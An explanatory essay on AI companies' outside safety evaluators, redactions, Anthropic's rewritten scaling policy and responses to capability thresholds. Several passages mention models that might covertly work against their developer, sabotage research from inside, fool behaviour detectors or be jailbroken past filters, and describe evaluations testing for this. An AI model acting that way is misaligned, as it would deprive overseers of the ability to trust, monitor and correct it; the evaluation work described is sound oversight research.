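METR lists two shorter visits from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, that both uncovered new vulnerabilities. In each, outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. A company can look for such flaws itself, but it has less reason to publish them.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models.

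Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to the six evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason. The rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

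METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what they covered (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

These are generous terms, and so far Anthropic gives them only to METR. The company plans three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic will consider giving it broader rights after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without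 approval, subject to redactions. Building trust gradually makes some sense, but it means a newcomer has to please the company before it can publish freely.

### The assessors' terms at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see depending on their task, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained versions of models.

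The tasks, as the blogger thezvi describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are much narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

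Apollo can interview staff, but mostly those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its findings. That offers protection, but an employee who knows of a broken rule would still have to speak through a channel OpenAI controls.

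None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessment teams.

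| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it assess? | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Whom can it talk to? | Anthropic's staff, much as a colleague would | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved | Approved researchers |
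| What can the company keep out of print? | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | Results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These are useful studies by capable groups, and no AI law forced OpenAI to allow them. But as thezvi observes, none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may reveal a lot about OpenAI's models but barely raise the chance of detecting a broken promise.

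### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

Both companies choose their own evaluators. A company that wanted an easy review could pick a friendly reviewer or stop inviting a critical one. This is less of a worry in the first round because METR and Apollo have reputations to protect, but it may become more of one as more firms compete for the work.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is in tension with that standard. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that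 Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it still has a commercial relationship to protect, and a harsh report on Claude would criticize a product that its own staff use every day.

Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, and that it is paying because neither exists yet. Under pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund and someone else would assign the evaluators. That would address both who chooses the evaluators and who pays them, but a company would still control what the evaluators saw.

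METR is in a stronger position. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. As long as that money does not come from the companies it reviews, METR does not depend on their goodwill for funding, but it still needs their data to do the work.

### The problem of redaction

The evidence that best shows how dangerous a model is may also show competitors how to build one. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to keep it secret, but a company could give the same reason to hide bad news. Readers who see only that the evidence was withheld cannot tell which motive the company had.

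METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how the problem grows. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review and to redact any part of it, but did neither.

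METR had far more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

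Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but it also meant Anthropic had more information to protect. The redactions were a considerable loss to readers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts could not check whether they would have read it the same way. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap and so increase the danger.

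That argument is plausible, and it would also be convenient for a company about to sell shares. The public gained METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement, which is better evidence of METR's independence than any contract clause.

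METR did this work under a separate arrangement that began before the embedded programme and allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. The embedded team's redaction categories are narrower, so more should be published. How much more will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets them, since a category such as training methods could cover a great deal.

Some of the damage from withholding evaluation evidence is avoidable. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, proposes disclosing for each evaluation who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Readers could then judge how much weight a conclusion deserves even when they can't see the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could check the unredacted evidence and confirm or dispute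 the conclusion. However, one measure under discussion would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but shrink the already small pool of people able to give a second opinion.

### Dependence on the company's consent

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that an AI company can end an evaluator's access or decline to renew it, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners, and the evaluator knows this when writing the report.

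The negotiations over these arrangements show how much depends on the company's attitude. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Yet *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, quotes two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's position had softened within days. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

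Former OpenAI staff describe similar bargaining there. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. By Balesni's account, nobody had a good answer when Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the clearest example of how dependence affects a report. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, two days on site. The investigation took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They edited the report's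 structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

They deserve credit for admitting this. Evaluators with less money or a weaker reputation would feel the same pressure and might not mention it. The pressure will also be greatest when the findings are worst, which is when the public most needs a frank report.

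Publicity gives evaluators some protection. Anthropic announced METR's terms in detail, so removing the team or starting to veto its reports would prompt questions. An evaluator on a short contract has less protection. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI ends after four months, and OpenAI can let it lapse without giving a reason.

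## What can one company promise when its competitors promise nothing?

Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they can do nothing about a competitor that never made any. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) largely because of this problem. In earlier versions, the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, omits this promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

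### What Anthropic changed

For each dangerous ability, the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic will adopt whatever its competitors do and, separately, those it thinks every leading developer should adopt. For example, if a model could help a well-funded team create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic promises to protect it at least as well as its current models, to extend those protections to more uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early.

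Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that its model will not make such an attack significantly more likely, even if someone tries to steal the model. That would probably require about the fourth of the five security levels defined by the American research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. The old policy required Anthropic itself to have that kind of security.

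Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not weaken any it already had in place. It also dropped a threshold that was close to applying. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. Anthropic probably did not design the rewrite around one model, since Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had been pushing for it since February 2025. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

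Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with the non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company publicly grades its own progress toward these goals.

### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic says its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, and the results were still unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

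The second reason is that governments were slow to act. American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level.

Finally, Anthropic says that some of the safeguards are beyond what any company can build alone. RAND's fifth and highest level of security is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. RAND describes this level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected that option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

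Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold does not by itself justify dropping the promise. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold in 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and the burden was reasonable. At higher levels, the same caution might mean stopping work for years. The harm from such a pause, to Anthropic or to the world, would depend mainly on what other companies did in the meantime.

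### The argument in numbers

Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all AI developers. If a careful company stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

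Suppose company A's models add 4 points of risk to the world and company B's add 6. If A pauses, its 4 points disappear. But B may gain A's customers, researchers and investors, and it no longer has a careful rival to keep up with, so its risk rises by x. The total goes from 10 to 6 + x, so the pause reduces total risk only if x is below 4.

| | A's risk | B's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 4 | 6 | 10 |
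| A pauses and x is 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| A pauses and x is 5 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Company A's absolute risk is 4 points for as long as it continues. Its marginal risk is the amount by which total risk would fall if it stopped, which is 4 − x, where x is the risk other companies would add as a result. If x is 1, A's marginal risk is 3 points. If x is 5, its marginal risk is −1, and A can claim that the world is safer with it in the race.

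B can reason the same way. Suppose that a pause by B would raise A's risk by 7 points. B's 6 points would vanish, but A's risk would go from 4 to 11, so the total would again rise from 10 to 11. Neither company should then pause alone, and the total stays at 10 even though a joint pause would bring it to zero. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic describes. Karnofsky is more pessimistic and doubts that companies could solve the problem by agreement. He thinks some firms not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

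The dispute over the rewrite is largely about the size of x, the risk B adds when A pauses, which nobody has measured. It should be small if B is far behind, because B cannot quickly build what A declined to build. It also depends on how careful B is. If B took over all of A's business and handled it as safely as A did, x would be 4 and the pause would not change the total risk. The pause would do harm only if B were less careful than A or sped up.

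The length of the pause also matters. Customers may stay through a two-week delay, but they will leave during a two-year one. Karnofsky believed meeting the old policy's higher standards could have required a pause of years. A company that kept doing safety research during a pause and shared the results might lower B's risk. Anthropic expects the opposite, because it thinks a company that falls behind can no longer study the most dangerous models.

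A pause might also persuade governments to act. Suppose x is 5, so that a pause by A would normally do harm, but there is a chance q that it leads to new rules that cut B's risk from 6 points to 3. The expected total is then 3q + 11(1 − q), or 11 − 8q, which is below 10 whenever q is greater than one in eight. Someone should therefore favour a pause if they think it has a 20% chance of prompting such rules, but not if they put the chance at 5%.

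Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted collective action. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a company that paused alone would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw. Williams and Freund's view and Karnofsky's are both guesses about politics. Anthropic's estimate of x deserves some extra suspicion because a high value allows the company to keep selling its models.

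### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic has retained some of its promises to wait. In an appendix to the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it makes three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
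| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own reduction of risk is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

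The two promises to delay apply only to models past the automated-research threshold. In the example's terms, Anthropic promises to wait when B is far behind or just as careful, which are the cases where a pause is least likely to backfire.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if even one close competitor is careless. The company rewrote its policy to prepare for that situation, which may well be the most likely one. After February, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, but this commits it only to thinking about a pause.

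The evidence will also be hard to get. To show that it is in the lead, Anthropic has to know what rivals are building in secret. To show that its competitors are careful, it needs evidence about every one of them, so a single secretive company can prevent the commitment from applying. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement, and the default when it is unsure is to carry on.

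Karnofsky defends that default. He argues that if Anthropic had promised to pause unless it could prove its rivals were careless, it might have to take a very costly step that nobody thought was wise. He sees the appendix mainly as a statement of intent that could do little good or harm. Williams and Freund are more enthusiastic about the promise to match better safeguards, because it gives a company that improves its own safety some influence over Anthropic's. But the company has that influence only if it publishes enough for Anthropic to judge the safeguard and its cost.

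### Using competitors as a justification

If neither promise to delay applies, Anthropic can go ahead with a dangerous model as long as it justifies the decision in a Risk Report. It must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and admit when that risk is significant even if the marginal risk is small. With x at 3, company A would have to disclose its 4 points of absolute risk as well as the 1 point it adds on balance. If Anthropic relies on the smaller figure, it must also make extra disclosures, and if that argument plays a major role, it needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

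This procedure makes the argument visible, but Anthropic names no level of absolute risk that would be too high regardless of what its competitors did. It must also weigh the benefits of going ahead, but some of these would count in favour of almost any model. For example, in its first Risk Report, Anthropic listed benefits that come from being a leading AI company, such as informing the world about AI and showing that safety practices are workable.

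OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to a high standard, but a clause on marginal risk lets it lower that standard. OpenAI may do so only after rigorously confirming that another developer has already built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

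Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. The promise to stay ahead of the rival would by itself allow OpenAI to drop to 61%. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of that drop, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase. The condition also works less well if many companies rely on it. If the total risk is 100 points and each of ten companies adds 2, each can call its own contribution minor, but together they add 20.

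Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, which the company has since revised, was looser than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because, it said, they would do much less good if only some developers adopted them. It also said that its own use of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did something similar. It did not promise to verify what its competitors were doing, to announce a change, or to stay ahead of the weakest developer. Anthropic moved towards Google DeepMind's approach by separating its own plans from its advice to the industry, but it took on more duties to explain itself.

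### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The sharpest criticism of the rewrite came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Karnofsky replies that the policy had always included an exception for reckless competitors.

That exception existed, but it was narrower than the new rule. After the 2024 revision, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own contribution, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. thezvi compares this to breaking the glass in an emergency. Under the new policy, Anthropic needs no emergency to be the first to pass a threshold without the safeguards it recommends to everyone else. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic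 used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if others were lax, but it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if others are strict or if it has a clear lead.

Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He may be describing his intentions accurately, but the people who relied on the policy had only its text to go by. Williams and Freund note that many readers thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

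The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. thezvi does not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic was right to drop its unworkable old policy, but that people who break promises should still be held to account. Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that loosening a commitment is wrong, but he also says it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons.

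That standard is hard to apply because outsiders often can't tell good reasons from bad ones. The company holds most of the evidence about its models, costs and competitors. A presumption against loosening promises protects people who have to rely on them without seeing that evidence. But a company that expects to be punished for every correction will either keep bad rules or promise very little in the first place.

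Karnofsky's best evidence is his account of how the old policy worked inside the company. He counts the filters against biological weapons as a partial success because he thinks they would have been weaker without the policy. He is unsure, though, whether they deserved all the effort they received. Many departments had to cooperate to make the filters work, and the policy made it clear to everyone that the goal mattered. That goal was ambitious but achievable for Anthropic. The next level of safeguards was so far out of reach that staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon.

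He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because finding otherwise could have been extremely damaging to the company. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His first-hand account supports changing the rule, but it is also a reason to read the company's earlier risk assessments more carefully, since the people who wrote them were under that pressure.

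Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the commitment and pause, which Anthropic believed would cost it the ability to do safety research. The second was to keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. The third was to drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. thezvi agrees that announcing the change early was better than breaking the rule on the day it applied.

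They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. They also argue that if the real obstacle is collective action, the company's own logic requires it to press harder for regulation. Anthropic has since taken a step in that direction. By January 15, 2027, it plans to publish proposals for how governments could control the pace of AI development, or explain why it has decided not to.

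They first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. Their final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

### The Roadmap's record so far

The Roadmap is the best available test of whether Anthropic keeps the smaller promises it now makes. Anthropic (2026) logs every change to its goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording, so readers can compare each change with the original.

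| Goal set in February 2026 | Original deadline | Result by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Study how keeping more customer data could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Met, but Anthropic set no further goal |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Met, by Anthropic's account |
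| Make sure that Claude's training matches its published constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find more weaknesses in its own filters than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Met early |

The goal for testing filters was specific enough that Anthropic could fail to meet it. The company had been paying outsiders to find ways past its filters against biological weapons, and it wanted an internal method that could beat all of them combined. It compared its automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

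The goal on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, went less well. Anthropic had planned to test thoroughly whether its methods for detecting bad behaviour could be fooled, but it did only some of this work. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Both decisions may be sensible, but since Anthropic retired the goal, the Roadmap has had several dated goals for security, safeguards and policy and none for alignment, which means making sure that models do not act against people's wishes. Alignment is arguably the hardest of the four problems, and Anthropic says it is still working out which goals would help.

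Anthropic also graded itself generously at times. One experimental project was to build a small, highly secure research environment. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more basic security improvements. In October it declared the work broadly achieved, although it had not focused on the physical security controls that were part of the plan. Readers know about this gap only because Anthropic disclosed it, and they can't check the rest of the grading.

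This record somewhat supports the idea that candour makes a commitment more credible. Anthropic set goals it thought it could reach, reached most of them, and was open about where it fell short. It had less reason to hide a failure than under the old policy, because no failure would have forced it to stop training.

For the same reason, the record is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a large sacrifice. None of these goals could have delayed a profitable model. Anthropic also removed its most demanding promise before keeping it could require much sacrifice, so people may reasonably expect it to do the same with the next one. thezvi concludes that Anthropic now offers only statements of intent, so outsiders must decide whether they trust its leaders. That is slightly overstated, because Anthropic still has promises it could break, such as those to publish Risk Reports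 and obtain approvals. But he is largely right that it offers only statements of intent about when it would stop. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 is better evidence of its leaders' intentions than anything in the Roadmap.

### Have competitors followed?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like Risk Reports or a Roadmap. Semafor reported that shortly before Anthropic dropped its promise, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

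OpenAI did not immediately follow Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reaffirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that framework, OpenAI still promised to halt development of any model that reached a "Critical" threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

In August, OpenAI unilaterally paused part of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

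The episode counts against the view that competition makes any unilateral slowdown impossible, but it is much weaker evidence that a company could sustain a long one. Karnofsky had predicted only that no leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like the RSP, and two weeks is short enough to be consistent with that. OpenAI has continued to accept some delay since then. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

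OpenAI told Axios in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so its written commitments may still change. The current version includes a promise to halt at the Critical threshold, the kind of rule Anthropic gave up. If OpenAI drops that promise, Williams and Freund's worry will look justified, although it would be hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced the decision.

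OpenAI has also said that it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and press for international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop. Such an agreement could lead both companies in the example to pause, which neither would do alone. But each would need a way to verify that the other had stopped, and a reason not to be the first to start again.

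## What has happened when a model reached a threshold?

Companies have no agreement to stop together, so each decides alone what to do when one of its models reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic has faced that decision twice, over biological weapons in May 2025 and over automated research in November 2026. OpenAI's nearest equivalent came in September 2026, when it shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests. The companies took some action in all three cases, but a written policy clearly required it only in the May 2025 case.

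### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a positive case that a new model was far enough from the thresholds. If it did, the version in force in May 2025 allowed it to deploy the model with its existing safeguards. If a model had passed a threshold, the company had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place before deploying it and confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing stronger.

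Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic could not clear, because evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, Obsolete reported. Anthropic had no proof that a novice could do this.

Anthropic released the model on May 22 with ASL-3 safeguards and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. The safeguards included classifiers from which only trusted users could be exempted, rewards for outsiders who found ways past the classifiers, and tighter security around the weights. The policy required these steps because Anthropic could not show that the model was safe under the old safeguards, and its only alternative was to withhold it. The if-then commitment worked roughly as its inventors had intended, because the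 company did not have to settle whether the danger was real before protecting against it.

### The security standard that changed first

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a very capable government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

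Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all the filters, than through theft of the weights. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal them. For automated research, the company mainly feared sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, which generally involves no theft.

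Obsolete's reporting questioned what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. It focused on a different retreat, the missing definition of ASL-4, but the question also applies to the security change. Anthropic disclosed that change and its reasons, but the timing is harder to defend. The change came days before the standard first applied, so outsiders never learned whether Anthropic had met the older version, though it may well have.

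The reasoning also has a gap, because a single thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model, and the company can't recall stolen weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. If 20 employees could steal the weights and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft would be about 2% a year. Whether that is low enough depends on what the model can do. Anthropic itself worries more about insiders at higher levels of capability. For models past the automated-research threshold, it now recommends that developers guard against malicious employees with the greatest possible access, and that internal controls restrain the chief executive too.

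Anthropic made the decision on ASL-4 on March 31, 2025, according to the changelog. It explained there that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining the next level in advance would add needless complexity. That is a fair point about policy design, but Anthropic relaxed two requirements in the two months before a model first triggered ASL-3.

Safeguards did not always stay on after they were activated. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months that its filters were off on contractor platforms. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company later raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still called the risk low. The policy sets off a formal procedure when a model crosses a threshold, but not when a safeguard fails unnoticed.

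### How Anthropic measures automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold into a lower level, for automating entry-level research work, and a higher level, for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic dropped the lower level when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, leaving two ways for a model to reach the threshold.

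Under the first criterion, replacement, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

The second route is acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate. It compares the rate with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

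A doubled rate means that two normal years of gains happen in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together count as a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one.

This is very different from doubling what each researcher gets done. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that overall progress had only about doubled. The employees' figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may be too high, but even an accurate figure would not mean that progress had sped up by the same amount, because experiments still take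 time to run and writing code faster does not help much if the underlying idea is bad.

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 to better match its intentions, and again in July to address cases where the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its old pace because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. AI has then doubled progress compared with a world without it, but this doesn't cross the threshold under the July wording. But a company that gets half its progress from AI depends on AI for much of its research, and its staff may struggle to oversee that work whether or not the pace is rising.

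### The August Risk Report

By the time Anthropic had to apply this wording, its tests could no longer show whether a model had reached the threshold. In May, METR had judged that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public text.

On August 14 Anthropic published its second Risk Report. It again rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is, because models had saturated the company's best tests of research tasks. A saturated test, on which models get nearly everything right, cannot distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one, so Anthropic had to rely more on signs of how fast its research was moving. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported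 that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

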